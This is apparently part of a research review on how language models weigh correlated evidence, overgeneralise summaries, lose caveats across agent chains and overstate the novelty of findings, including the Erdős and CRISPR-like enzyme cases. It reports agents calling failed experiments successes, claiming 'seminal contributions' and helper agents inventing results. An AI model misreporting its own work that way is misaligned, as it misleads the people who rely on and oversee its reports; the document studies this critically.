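Reports that share a source can contain different mistakes, for example when two analysts interview the same witness on different days. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated how much evidence such reports add in a simple case where each is right 65% of the time. Three agreeing reports from one source count as three independent reports if their errors are unrelated, about 1.7 if the correlation is 0.3, about 1.3 if it is 0.6, and only 1 if the reports are copies.

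In one experiment, language models received sets of reports along with a full description of how the reports depended on one another. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighted the reports almost perfectly, while Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model running without extended reasoning, treated three copies as about 2.9 independent reports. The best models can therefore weight reports correctly when they are told how the reports depend on one another, but an agent searching the web or a company's files usually has to work that out for itself.

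A model may recognise that two papers share a source and still count them as independent evidence. A clinical trial often produces several papers, and *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models treat them as one study. On three medical topics, GPT-5.5 correctly picked out the paper from a new trial in all 30 attempts. But when it assessed the evidence in separate calls, it marked a second paper from the original trial as independent corroboration all 15 times. For a claim about a migraine drug, for example, it counted a later analysis of the first trial as a new study. Three topics are a small sample, and the repeated attempts used the same material, so they are better evidence that the error is consistent than that it is common.

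News has the same problem on a larger scale. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, found that about 19% of 200,000 English-language articles had a near-copy at another outlet. They then showed models false claims about invented people, so the models had little evidence besides the reports. Phi4, a small model, accepted 21% of the claims after one report and 90% after three identical reprints from different outlets. Adding a note that all three were reprints of one wire story lowered this only to 82%, which was not a significant change. The same note lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate from 76% to zero.

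These are older models, and their errors don't follow the supplier calculation exactly. For instance, ten reprints persuaded phi4 less than three reprints did. Llama 3.2, another small model, accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from a single outlet, but 71% when each came from a different outlet. It seems to have responded to the number of outlet names, which is weak evidence of how many journalists had checked the story.

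### Summaries that make broader claims

Summaries can also make a finding seem to apply to more people than the researchers studied. One trial found that weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The broader claim would affect more treatment decisions, so the finding looks more valuable.

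*Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original abstracts and articles. The study counted a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category without a quantity ("the drug is effective"), put a past result in the present tense, or turned a result into a recommendation. Summaries by six of the ten models were significantly more likely than the original texts to contain broad conclusions. The exceptions were GPT-3.5 Turbo and three versions of Claude.

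An instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies generally made things worse, raising the odds of a broad conclusion to 1.9 times their level under a plain request. The table gives the results for 100 medical abstracts, only 20 of which originally contained a broad conclusion.

| Model | Broad summaries, plain request | Broad summaries, accuracy request |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
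| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may have made them more likely, much as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one. They didn't test this explanation and tried only one wording of the request.

The study also compared models with people, using expert summaries of 100 medical articles from NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The experts' conclusions were not significantly broader than those of the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. But this comparison included only GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, all among the six models that exaggerated. The human authors were also specialists writing for other specialists, and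 other writers, such as university press officers, might have overgeneralized more.

Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, calls Peters and Chin-Yee's study careful but advises some scepticism, noting that it defines overgeneralization very specifically. A summary that changed "was associated with" to "is associated with" could count, and Peters and Chin-Yee didn't assess whether the evidence justified the broader wording. Their figures measure departures from the original text, including some that wouldn't mislead anyone.

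Developers have since replaced all ten models with newer ones, and nobody appears to have published a direct rerun. The closest study from 2026, *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues), measured changes in certainty instead of scope. It asked models to rewrite single scientific findings as news. Claude Opus 4.7 made the finding sound more certain in 32% of cases and less certain in 24%. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the figures were 50% and 20%. GPT-5.4 made findings sound less certain more often than it made them sound more certain (31% against 15%). These models are also no longer the latest, but the results suggest that exaggeration depends on the model and isn't an unavoidable part of summarising.

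The two studies disagree about possible remedies. In tests by Belem and colleagues, explicitly telling models to preserve certainty helped. The models then strengthened claims about as often as they weakened them, though they still altered around 40% of them. Peters and Chin-Yee found fewer broad conclusions when they set models to give their least random output, but Belem and colleagues found that the same kind of setting produced more changes in certainty. A change that preserves a claim's scope may therefore not preserve its caveats.

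*Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that, in some fields, a language model rated a paper's main result as stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion section. An agent that can't get past a paywall may have only the abstract.

### When agents summarise one another

A chain of agents could repeat most of the commission's errors. Suppose a search agent finds a lawsuit that may involve the buyer's supplier, and notes that the company name matches but the address doesn't. Three other agents read the note and mention the lawsuit in their summaries but leave out the address mismatch. A lead agent receives four documents mentioning the lawsuit, writes that several reports point to legal trouble, and puts this in the headline. When the buyer asks for more, the agents search again, and the lawsuit takes up half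 of the next report.

No published experiment appears to have followed a finding through such a chain and measured how its apparent importance changes. No one seems to have tested whether a reader's follow-up questions lead agents to overstate a topic's importance in later reports. Researchers have tested some of the individual steps, but mostly with text they supplied themselves, so the results don't show how agents describe their own research.

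The most direct evidence is that models drop caveats when they paraphrase. Belem and colleagues had models paraphrase sentences from radiology reports, then paraphrase their own output, for five rounds in total. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20% of the sentences more certain after one round and 40% after five. With scientific findings, most of the change happened in the first round. The radiology sentences contained about three times as many expressions of uncertainty per word as the scientific findings, so there may have been more of them left to remove in later rounds.

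Caveats can also disappear because the system has nowhere to record them. *Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication* (2025) describes a system in which one agent interviews a person, another extracts the information and a third answers questions about it. The storage format didn't adequately separate stated facts from inferences and uncertain claims, so the third agent presented all of them with equal confidence.

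How accurately agents pass on a message also depends on their instructions. In an earlier experiment, 15 agents passed a message along a chain with little distortion, but the researchers had told them to be as accurate as possible. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) describes repeating the experiment without that instruction and attributes the earlier accuracy to the prompt. A developer who asks each agent for its most striking results shouldn't expect the same accuracy.

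Having more agents check a finding may help less than it seems. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that three agents that share an underlying model, document collection or search tool may supply much less independent evidence than their three separate messages appear to. They can make the same mistake for the same reason, even if none has read the others' work.

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) studied how knowledge is lost when agents work in a chain, each leaving a note of at most 300 characters for the next. The agents explored small simulated worlds with hidden rules. After eight agents, a chain had accumulated about as much knowledge as a single agent with a full memory gained in four attempts. Most of the loss came from basing each note on the previous one. In the worlds where the loss was greatest, notes of the same length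 recovered 70% to 82% of it when the agents writing them could consult the complete record.

Liu measured missing knowledge and did not measure inflated importance, but access to the record should help with both. In the supplier example, a lead agent that could open the original documents would find that all four reports came from one lawsuit and that an address doesn't match.

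## How often do AI agents present known or minor results as new and important?

Nobody has measured how often AI agents in general present known or minor results as new and important. The closest estimate comes from experts who judged that 24% of 50 AI-written research documents copied the substance of earlier work. Most of the other evidence is single cases, and in one of the best known, an executive rather than the model called old results new. Agents have also described failed experiments as successes and routine work as important. But in one detailed evaluation they hid nothing, and part of the problem was that they gave up on promising ideas too early.

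### Copied research ideas

In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) gave AI-written research documents to 13 experts in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. They told the experts to assume that each document was plagiarised and to look for its source in earlier papers. Reviewers in previous studies had typically scored documents for novelty without suspecting plagiarism.

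Thirty-six of the documents were new proposals by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, on topics the experts knew well. The other 14 were examples that researchers had already published to show what their systems could do. Four were proposals from a study by Si and colleagues, and ten were papers by The AI Scientist, a system that automates research from the idea to the write-up. When an expert gave a document one of the two highest similarity scores, Gupta and Pruthi asked the researchers who wrote the earlier papers whether they agreed, and adjusted the score if they didn't.

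| Score | Meaning | Documents | Documents on which earlier authors replied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | The method matches one or two earlier papers point by point | 9 | 7 |
| 4 | Much of the method combines two or three earlier papers | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | Fairly similar to existing methods, with no exact match | 16 | 4 |
| 2 | Slightly similar, mostly new | 14 | 2 |
| 1 | Completely new | 2 | 0 |

The 24% refers to the 12 documents that kept a 4 or 5 after the earlier authors had replied. Another six had the same scores, but Gupta and Pruthi couldn't reach the earlier authors. Counting those six would raise the figure to 36%. The authors who replied upheld a high score for 12 of 18 documents, and if those who couldn't be reached had done so at the same rate, the figure would be 32%. The sample is also small, so sampling error alone could put the true share for documents like these anywhere between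 about 14% and 37%.

The model presented borrowed methods without naming their sources, and an automated check then failed to catch this. In the system that produced the new proposals, a model searches for up to 100 related papers, picks the ten most similar and decides whether the proposal is substantially the same as any of them. This check removes only about 1% of proposals, and every document that scored 5 had passed a check of this kind.

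Researchers missed the copying too. Five of the 14 published examples had a confirmed score of 4 or 5, compared with seven of the 36 new proposals. These numbers are too small to show that the published examples were worse, but selecting them for display hadn't removed the copies. Si and colleagues also found that expert reviewers considered AI-written proposals more novel than human-written ones, yet two of the four proposals the team published as examples were largely borrowed. An expert's impression that a proposal is novel is better evidence of how it is written than of whether someone has already done the work.

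Gupta and Pruthi included no human-written documents, so we can't conclude from their study that AI systems copy more than people do. Human researchers also repeat earlier work, as the 160 conference submissions collected by Liu and colleagues showed. Experts who expect plagiarism may see it too readily, and authors may be quick to recognise their own ideas in someone else's proposal. But the experts had limited time and could have missed sources, so Gupta and Pruthi consider their figure a lower bound.

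### Erdős problems that were only listed as open

In October 2025 the mathematicians Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney used GPT-5 to search the literature on problems that Thomas Bloom's website of Erdős problems listed as open. The model found published solutions to ten of them. Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, wrote on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems. On Bloom's website, "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution. He called Weil's post a dramatic misrepresentation, and Weil deleted it.

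The model correctly identified the solutions as existing work, since it returned papers by other people. The results were new to Bloom and useful to anyone who might have spent months on a solved problem, but they had already been published. Weil made the error, which was easy to make because "found" is ambiguous. "GPT-5 found solutions to ten open problems" is roughly true if "found" means "located" but false if it means "devised".

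Later cases were harder to judge because AI systems wrote the proofs themselves. Several of these proofs were correct, but mathematicians later found that the answers had already been published, as with problem 897. The model may have worked out the proof independently or reproduced something from its training data. Either way, the people who treated the result as new share the mistake, because a website's "open" label is weak evidence that no solution exists.

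The label "open" is particularly unreliable for the problems that AI systems solve. Suppose a website lists 600 problems as open, but 30 of them have a forgotten solution in an old paper. Suppose also that an AI system can solve half of those 30, because existing methods are enough, but only 2% of the 570 that are really open. It will produce about 15 proofs of old results and 11 of new ones. Previously solved problems would then make up only 5% of the list but about 57% of the problems the system solved.

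These numbers are invented, but a real search had similar results. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran Google's Gemini on 700 problems that the website listed as open, and people then checked the promising answers. The team resolved the status of 13 problems. Gemini found solutions that seemed new for five of them, and the other eight already had solutions in the literature. Feng and colleagues concluded that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. They reported the eight as already solved, which shows that a careful developer can report novelty correctly even when its model misjudges it.

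Terence Tao, who helps maintain a public list of AI contributions to the Erdős problems, attaches several warnings to it. The problems vary enormously in difficulty. Many have never had a thorough literature search, so a problem listed as open may already have been solved. Some are badly worded, and an AI system can solve the literal statement without answering the question Erdős meant to ask. People also report successes far more often than failures, so counting the entries doesn't give a success rate.

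### The CRISPR-like enzyme system

A literature search can't detect unpublished work, and this limitation was central to a dispute in biology. CRISPR is a bacterial immune system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. In September 2026, Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that its agents had found something with a similar layout in viruses that infect bacteria, "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

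The agents were instructed to search a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, they worked for 21.5 hours without human input and filed 19 reports for people to review. One agent noticed a repeating pattern while reading the DNA next to an unusual enzyme. Before submitting a report, it counted the repeats, checked whether any known system looked similar and searched earlier publications. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, the company's scientists, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, called the enzymes a "novel family".

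Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, disagreed, saying that the finding matched work his team had been sharing with Claude (The Irish Times, 2026, *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, reprinted from The New York Times). He told Martínez Ron (2026, *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado sus*) that he had described the system in 2022. The dispute, which CNN also covered (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic’s announcement of a ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy. Here’s why*), extended to whether Claude had made the discovery independently. Anthropic answered that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team couldn't read them. Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than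 the company suggested.

If the Copenhagen work was unpublished, the agent may have judged the novelty correctly, because it searched the public record and the system apparently wasn't there. Anthropic's word "novel" is defensible in the same sense, but many readers will take "discovers" to mean that nobody had known of the system before, and by Mestre's account a team in Copenhagen had. Outsiders can't know whether the finding was new to the model, because they can't check whether any of the team's data reached it through training or during the search. Asking specialists in these enzymes before the announcement might have revealed the overlap.

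Nobody yet knows how important the system is either. Laboratory tests showed that the repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs, but Anthropic's scientists hadn't shown that the enzyme is active, and its function was still unknown in early October. The announcement's summary says this, but its opening paragraph describes restriction enzymes, Taq polymerase and CRISPR, which all began as oddities in nature and went on to transform biology or medicine. The comparison has some basis, because only a handful of known systems share the new system's features, and all of them can cut, copy or paste DNA. That is a good reason to study the enzyme further, but it doesn't make a similar success likely, because the opening paragraph leaves out all the oddities that came to nothing.

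In the first weeks of using Claude Mythos Preview, some Anthropic staff claimed that it had independently made major research contributions. When the company followed up, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than staff had thought, or of a different kind. In some apparent discoveries, the model had reliably carried out a method that a person had specified. The company followed up only on the positive claims, so it wouldn't have learned of any contributions that staff had underrated.

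### Declaring success after failed experiments

Agents have also exaggerated the importance of their own work. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, built a chain of six agents to turn a machine-learning idea into a finished paper. Gemini 2.5 Pro handled most of the planning and evaluation, while Claude models wrote the code, ran the experiments and drafted the text. The researchers tried four ideas. Three failed during the experiments or their evaluation, and the fourth led to a paper accepted by a conference for AI-written research.

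The agents reported success even when the experiments had clearly failed. They also described papers as the "first ever" in a field or as making "seminal contributions", regardless of the results. One agent went on to test a hypothesis even though its baseline, the standard method it was supposed to improve on, performed 95% below established benchmarks. Any comparison with that baseline would have been meaningless.

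Trehan and Chopra traced part of the problem to the files the agents read. The agent that evaluated an experiment relied on a summary written by the agent that had run it, and didn't examine the raw logs. If the summary mentioned a few encouraging numbers and left out the failure, so did the evaluation. The models therefore misjudged importance twice, first when they summarised the experiments and again when they wrote the paper.

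People corrected some of the exaggeration before anyone outside the project saw it. They ended most of the failed experiments themselves and edited the successful paper with Claude Code, including one round to tone down overoptimistic claims. The human reviewer at the conference gave the paper a borderline score and described it as mainly a negative result. Someone who read only the published paper would not know how the agents had originally described their work.

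The study shows that these errors happen but not how often. Trehan and Chopra tried only four ideas, and they noted problems as they came across them rather than counting them. The models they used also dated from 2025.

### Agents graded by researchers who had studied the same question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested a later model with more demanding judges. They gave an agent the central question of a paper that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but wasn't yet public. One of the paper's authors then graded the agent's result as a conference reviewer would. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

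With this design, an agent can't copy the answer, because nobody has published it, and a reviewer who has spent months on the question is hard to impress with an obvious result. But the method is slow, so the team studied only two papers. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike what it learned from. Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model usage and extra computing power for experiments.

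The reviewers rejected both papers, giving the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on tables 1 out of 6. Both scored 2 out of 4 for significance. For originality, the personas paper scored 3 out of 4 and the tables paper scored 2. The agents had handled the engineering without help, and the reviewers thought their initial ideas were reasonable, but the agents had trouble interpreting their results.

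The agent working on tables tried six approaches on a small scale and rejected them all within 14 hours, with about 110 hours remaining. It then argued that the kind of detector it had been looking for could not exist. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap" from a few unsuccessful attempts. If each test had a 30% chance of detecting an approach that worked, and three of the six approaches did work, the tests would still miss all three about a third of the time (0.7³ = 34%). The agent presented a weak negative result as a substantial finding and underrated the ideas it had dropped.

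The agents could detect weaknesses in their papers. Each could send its draft to another agent that saw only the finished paper and reviewed it for the conference. None of the 14 self-reviews recommended acceptance, and the last one on the tables paper made essentially the same objection as Nguyen, that six failed statistics can't rule out a detector. But they were more lenient than the human reviews. Most recommended a "weak reject", and they listed the fatal problems among many minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also gave too much weight to an outside AI reviewing tool that recommended acceptance, and mentioned its verdict in their final reports.

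Kirgis and colleagues looked for dishonesty in the agents' records and found almost none. Before the experiment, seven of 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would select favourable results or manipulate the statistics. Instead, the agents started with more marketable claims and dropped them when the evidence went against them. Helper agents invented or misrepresented results five times, but the lead agent caught every instance before the final draft. By contrast, Trehan and Chopra's agents called failures successes. The two studies used different models, instructions and tasks, so newer models may not fully explain the contrast.

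Both reviewers also complained that they couldn't tell what mattered. David Africa, who graded the paper on personas, found that heavy hedging often obscured what the agent had done and found, even though Africa considered one result potentially interesting. Training a language model on harmful advice can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, and the agent found that training on the style of such text alone didn't have this broad effect.

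The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. The agents also had to submit a paper and couldn't report that they had found nothing worth publishing, which may have led them to overstate a negative result. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the task on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and saw many of the same failures, so a single model or program is less likely to be the cause.

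### Measuring an overstated gain

Besides asking reviewers, researchers can judge how much a result matters by comparing it with other work. Suppose they ask a model to invent a training method, then compare it with a better, unpublished method devised by people. The model, which has only the results of its own experiments, describes its method as a major improvement.

The human method helps readers judge the size of the model's gain. If the human method improves a score by 10 points and the model's method improves it by 1, the model has achieved a tenth of the gain. Readers would want to know this before choosing a method, since 1 point might not justify the effort of switching. The model couldn't have made this comparison because it didn't know about the human method, and a researcher who has never seen a better method can honestly mistake a small gain for a large one. But a model can always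 check its claims against its own experiments, so not knowing about a better method doesn't excuse exaggerating what those experiments found.

If the model had already known about the human method, the comparison would say less about its ability to invent something new.

### Great ability and underrated results

Agents can still make important discoveries. In 2026, AI systems settled famous open problems, including Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A system that can do this may still be poor at judging novelty, because mathematicians had already established that these problems were open and that the answers mattered. An agent that searches a database for anything interesting must make both judgments itself.

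Models sometimes make the opposite mistake. Those that Zyskind tested made unstudied questions sound largely answered. The agents of Kirgis and colleagues underrated ideas instead of results. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration, but after five hours it settled on the first of three methods because of some early positive results and ignored the other two. Nobody knows whether the abandoned ideas would have worked, although both reviewers said the agents' initial ideas resembled the reviewers' own early approaches.

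Underrated results are harder to find than overrated ones. Rivals have a reason to check a discovery that a company announces, but usually nobody looks for an important result that an agent put in an appendix or left out. The records of Kirgis and colleagues are valuable partly because the team read what the agents had tried and discarded as well as what they submitted.

Models can also judge importance well when people have agreed on how to measure it. Security researchers rate a software flaw's severity by asking what an attacker could do with it and how easily. Anthropic's *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (April 2026) reported that expert contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports on flaws it had found. Their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%.

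This is much better than the record on research papers, because the levels have fairly clear definitions and a reviewer can often test a claim by attacking the program. The importance of a research result has no comparable test.

The 89% agreement may overstate how well the model judges severity. If 80% of the flaws deserved the same rating, a model that gave every flaw that rating would agree with the reviewers 80% of the time without distinguishing between them. Seeing the model's rating before choosing their own may also sway reviewers towards it. And severity is only one part of a flaw's value to the report's reader, since a severe flaw that the developer fixed last month deserves less attention than a moderate one that nobody has noticed.

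### Why there is no general rate

Estimating a general rate would require a representative sample of everything agents report, and these cases are far from representative. The Erdős and enzyme cases became known because somebody disputed a public claim. Of the 19 reports that Claude's agents filed on enzymes, the public heard mainly about the one Anthropic chose to announce. Gupta and Pruthi counted every document in their sample, but they studied research proposals and papers from 2024 systems, which may differ greatly from a 2026 agent's report on a company's files.

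The share of an agent's novelty claims that are wrong also depends on how many of its results were already known, even if its judgment stays the same. Suppose an agent recognises 80% of known results and calls everything else new. In a little-studied field where only 10 of its 100 results are known, it will call 92 results new and be wrong about two of them, or 2%. In a crowded field where 80 of the 100 are known, it will call 36 results new and be wrong about 16, or 44%. An error rate measured in the first field would therefore badly underestimate the rate in the second.

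The measured rate also depends on what counts as an error. Gupta and Pruthi's figure would have been 14% instead of 24% if they had counted only direct copies. Importance has no agreed threshold, so two reviewers can accept every number in a paper on personas and still disagree about whether the result was worth reporting.

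## How well do language models rate novelty and importance when asked?

An agent's report reflects both the model's judgment and its writing style. Researchers can test the judgment alone by giving a model an idea, asking for a score and comparing that score with an expert's. In the largest test of this kind, the models' scores were only weakly related to the experts' and were rarely very low or very high. But experts also disagree with one another, so even a perfect judge couldn't match all of them. Nearly all of this work concerns proposed ideas rather than finished findings, and there is more evidence about novelty than about importance.

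### A survey of 6,749 scientists

In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to rate hypotheses that AI models had generated from the scientists' own papers. They began with 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences. A model extracted each paper's research question, the background to that question and the authors' hypotheses. The researchers then gave only the question and background to 26 models, which proposed their own hypotheses.

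Each author rated five AI hypotheses from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and said how willing they would be to pursue each one. In all, 6,749 scientists took part. Removing low-quality responses left 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 of them.

Three LLM judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini Deep Research, rated the same hypotheses under the same instructions. On every quality, each judge's ratings had a correlation of at most 0.35 with the scientists', where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect positive one. The only judge with web search, o4-mini Deep Research, did best.

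The judges' ratings clustered in the upper middle of the scale, while the scientists used the extremes and rated weak ideas harshly. Telling the judges to give a 1 or a 9 when an idea was clearly poor or excellent increased the spread of their ratings (the standard deviation) by only 0.33 points.

In a separate test on 5,000 of the research questions, the judges rated both the authors' hypotheses and the AI ones. DeepSeek R1 gave the AI hypotheses an average of 7.30 for novelty and the authors' 6.20. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the averages were 6.67 and 4.36. The two kinds of hypothesis scored about the same for feasibility and probability.

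That gap may not be an error, because no scientist in the survey rated the authors' hypotheses. The instructions also defined novelty relative to a background text taken from the authors' own introduction. Authors write introductions to lead up to their hypotheses, so those hypotheses may look less surprising beside the text than an outsider's would. The expert reviewers in the study by Si and colleagues showed the same preference, judging AI-written proposals more novel than human ones.

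The scientists weren't neutral either. They knew that AI had produced the hypotheses, and they were more willing to pursue those that resembled their own. Senior scientists were less willing than others to pursue any of them, even when the quality ratings were the same.

The survey's closest measure of importance is scientists' willingness to pursue an idea, which depended more on probability than on novelty. When a scientist rated one hypothesis a point higher than another for probability, willingness was 0.31 points higher on a 7-point scale, compared with 0.12 points for novelty. Even a judge that measured novelty perfectly would therefore predict poorly which ideas scientists think are worth their time. Bao and colleagues didn't ask the judges about willingness.

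The researchers also checked how often each judge put two hypotheses in the same order of novelty as the scientist who had rated both. The judges' separate ratings matched the scientist's order in 30% to 43% of pairs, which is worse than tossing a coin. Ties explain much of this, because a judge that gives equal scores to 40% of pairs and guesses on the rest will be right 30% of the time. When the judges had to choose between the two hypotheses directly, they agreed with the scientist in 53% to 61% of cases. But their choices shifted when the researchers swapped the order of the hypotheses or asked which was worse instead of better.

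### Questions that judges liked and experts didn't

Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, had experts assess human and AI research questions side by side. Questions are easier to compare than full proposals because they don't yet commit anyone to a method. The study reconstructed 1,434 questions that researchers had pursued in 746 computer-science papers. Six models then read the earlier work behind each question and wrote five questions of their own.

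For 50 of these cases, two experts compared the authors' question with the best of GPT-5.5's five questions, without knowing which was which, and chose the less obvious one. Two LLM judges did the same.

| Evaluator | Chose the authors' question | Chose GPT-5.5's question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 78% | 14% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 56% | 38% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 82% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18% | 52% | 30% |

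The judges' figures look worse than they are, because GPT-5.5 had five attempts. If a judge scored six equally good questions at random and without ties, one of the model's five would rank first 83% of the time (5/6). The experts' choices are more informative, because both experts preferred the authors' single question to a question picked as the best of five.

An AI, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had worded the authors' questions too, so the judges weren't simply rewarding AI prose. The experts attributed the difference to scope. Many of GPT-5.5's questions were phrased as gaps in the literature ("it is unknown whether...") but proposed only a small change to one of the background papers.

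The researchers then had the judges score how closely each question stuck to a single paper, dataset or metric. On this measure, the judges favoured the authors' questions in 82% and 90% of cases. The judges' agreement with Expert 1 rose from 22% and 28% to 72% and 76%, but their agreement with Expert 2 rose only from 40% and 34% to 46% and 50%.

Sinhahajari and colleagues conclude that narrowness is a large part of what the judges had missed. That may be right, but always choosing the authors' question would have matched Expert 1 in 78% of cases and Expert 2 in 56%, which is better than either judge did. Although asking about narrowness moved the judges to the experts' side overall, it doesn't show that they can tell which particular questions are too narrow.

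A further test suggests that the judges gave questions higher originality scores for being narrow. When the researchers loosened the instructions for writing questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote broader ones, and the average originality score it gave them fell from 2.39 to 1.90 out of 3. A model may rate a very specific question as original because no paper has addressed exactly that question, even if any specialist could have thought of it.

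### Good reasons and cautious scores

*Think-Probe-Respond* (Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa, 2026) compared models' novelty scores with their stated reasons. It used a benchmark of 1,381 machine-learning ideas, each with a list of related papers, a human score from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel) and a written justification. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, scored the ideas in the benchmark's test set, which has 277 items according to *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026).

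The models mostly answered 3 or 4. Five of the six didn't correctly identify any ideas in category 1 or category 5. On macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives every category equal weight, the best model scored 17.1 out of 100. Picking categories at random would score about 20 if all five were equally common, and somewhat less if they weren't. The models' answers were off by about one category on average, but an answer of 3 can't be off by more than two.

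The models' written reasons were much better than their scores. They contained roughly 60% to 80% of the points in the human justifications about what was known and what was new. Schopf and colleagues conclude that the models often have more information about an idea's novelty than their scores reflect. In support of this, they found that a simple classifier using the internal states of open models gave better scores than prompting those models did.

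But the models also made many points that the experts hadn't, and a longer list will naturally include more of the right ones. Listing the similarities and differences between an idea and earlier work is also easier than deciding which of them matter. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026), which introduced the benchmark, found that models consistently try to identify something novel in an idea even when nothing in it is new. A model that finds one new and one familiar aspect in every idea may rate them all as moderately novel.

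### How one judge can overrate and underrate

Some of these results suggest that models overrate novelty, and others that they rate everything as average. Both can be true of a model that uses only a narrow part of the scale, because it rates weak ideas too high and strong ideas too low. If it also favours AI-written ideas, that is a separate error, which affects the ranking differently.

The table shows five invented ideas scored from 1 to 9. The first judge compresses the scale by adding 5 to a quarter of the expert's score and rounding to the nearest whole number. The second does the same, then adds 2 points if an AI system wrote the idea.

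| Idea | Written by | Expert | Compressed scale | Compressed scale, plus 2 for AI ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restates a known result | AI | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Slightly varies a known method | Person | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Applies a known method in a new field | AI | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Solves an old problem in a new way | Person | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Asks an important question for the first time | Person | 9 | 7 | 7 |

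The judge with the compressed scale overrates the weakest idea by 4 points and underrates the strongest by 2. Its average rating is 6.2, compared with the expert's 5, so it appears to overrate novelty if we compare only the averages and to underrate it if we compare only the ratings of the best idea.

This judge never ranks a worse idea above a better one, although it scores some equally. Its scores correlate with the expert's at 0.94. It is poorly calibrated but discriminates well between ideas.

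The bonus for AI ideas changes the order. A restatement of a known result now ranks above a small variation on a known method, and a routine application ranks above both of the strongest ideas. The correlation falls to 0.22. The bonus is far more damaging because compression leaves the scores so close together. Adding the same bonus to the expert's scores would produce two ties but no reversals.

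In the survey, no judge's ratings correlated with the scientists' above 0.35. Either the judges disagreed with the scientists about which hypotheses were novel, or the scientists' own ratings were very noisy. The judges' narrow range of scores can't by itself explain the low correlations, because a judge can use a narrow range and still rank ideas well. A preference for AI text can't explain them either, because AI models wrote every hypothesis that the scientists rated.

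A narrow range of ratings isn't always a mistake, because a poorly informed forecaster should stay near the average. If a forecaster's information has a correlation of only 0.35 with the right answer, the most accurate forecasts will vary about 35% as much as the answers do. Here the relevant average is the experts', which was near the middle of the scale in the survey, but the judges' ratings clustered above it. Urging a poorly informed judge to use more 1s and 9s would make it less accurate unless it also learned which ideas deserved them.

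Compressed scores make it hard for a reader of an agent's report to choose a cut-off. If the agent highlights every idea that the first judge scores at 6 or more, it will highlight four of the five, but if the cut-off is 8, it will highlight none.

### Rewording the question

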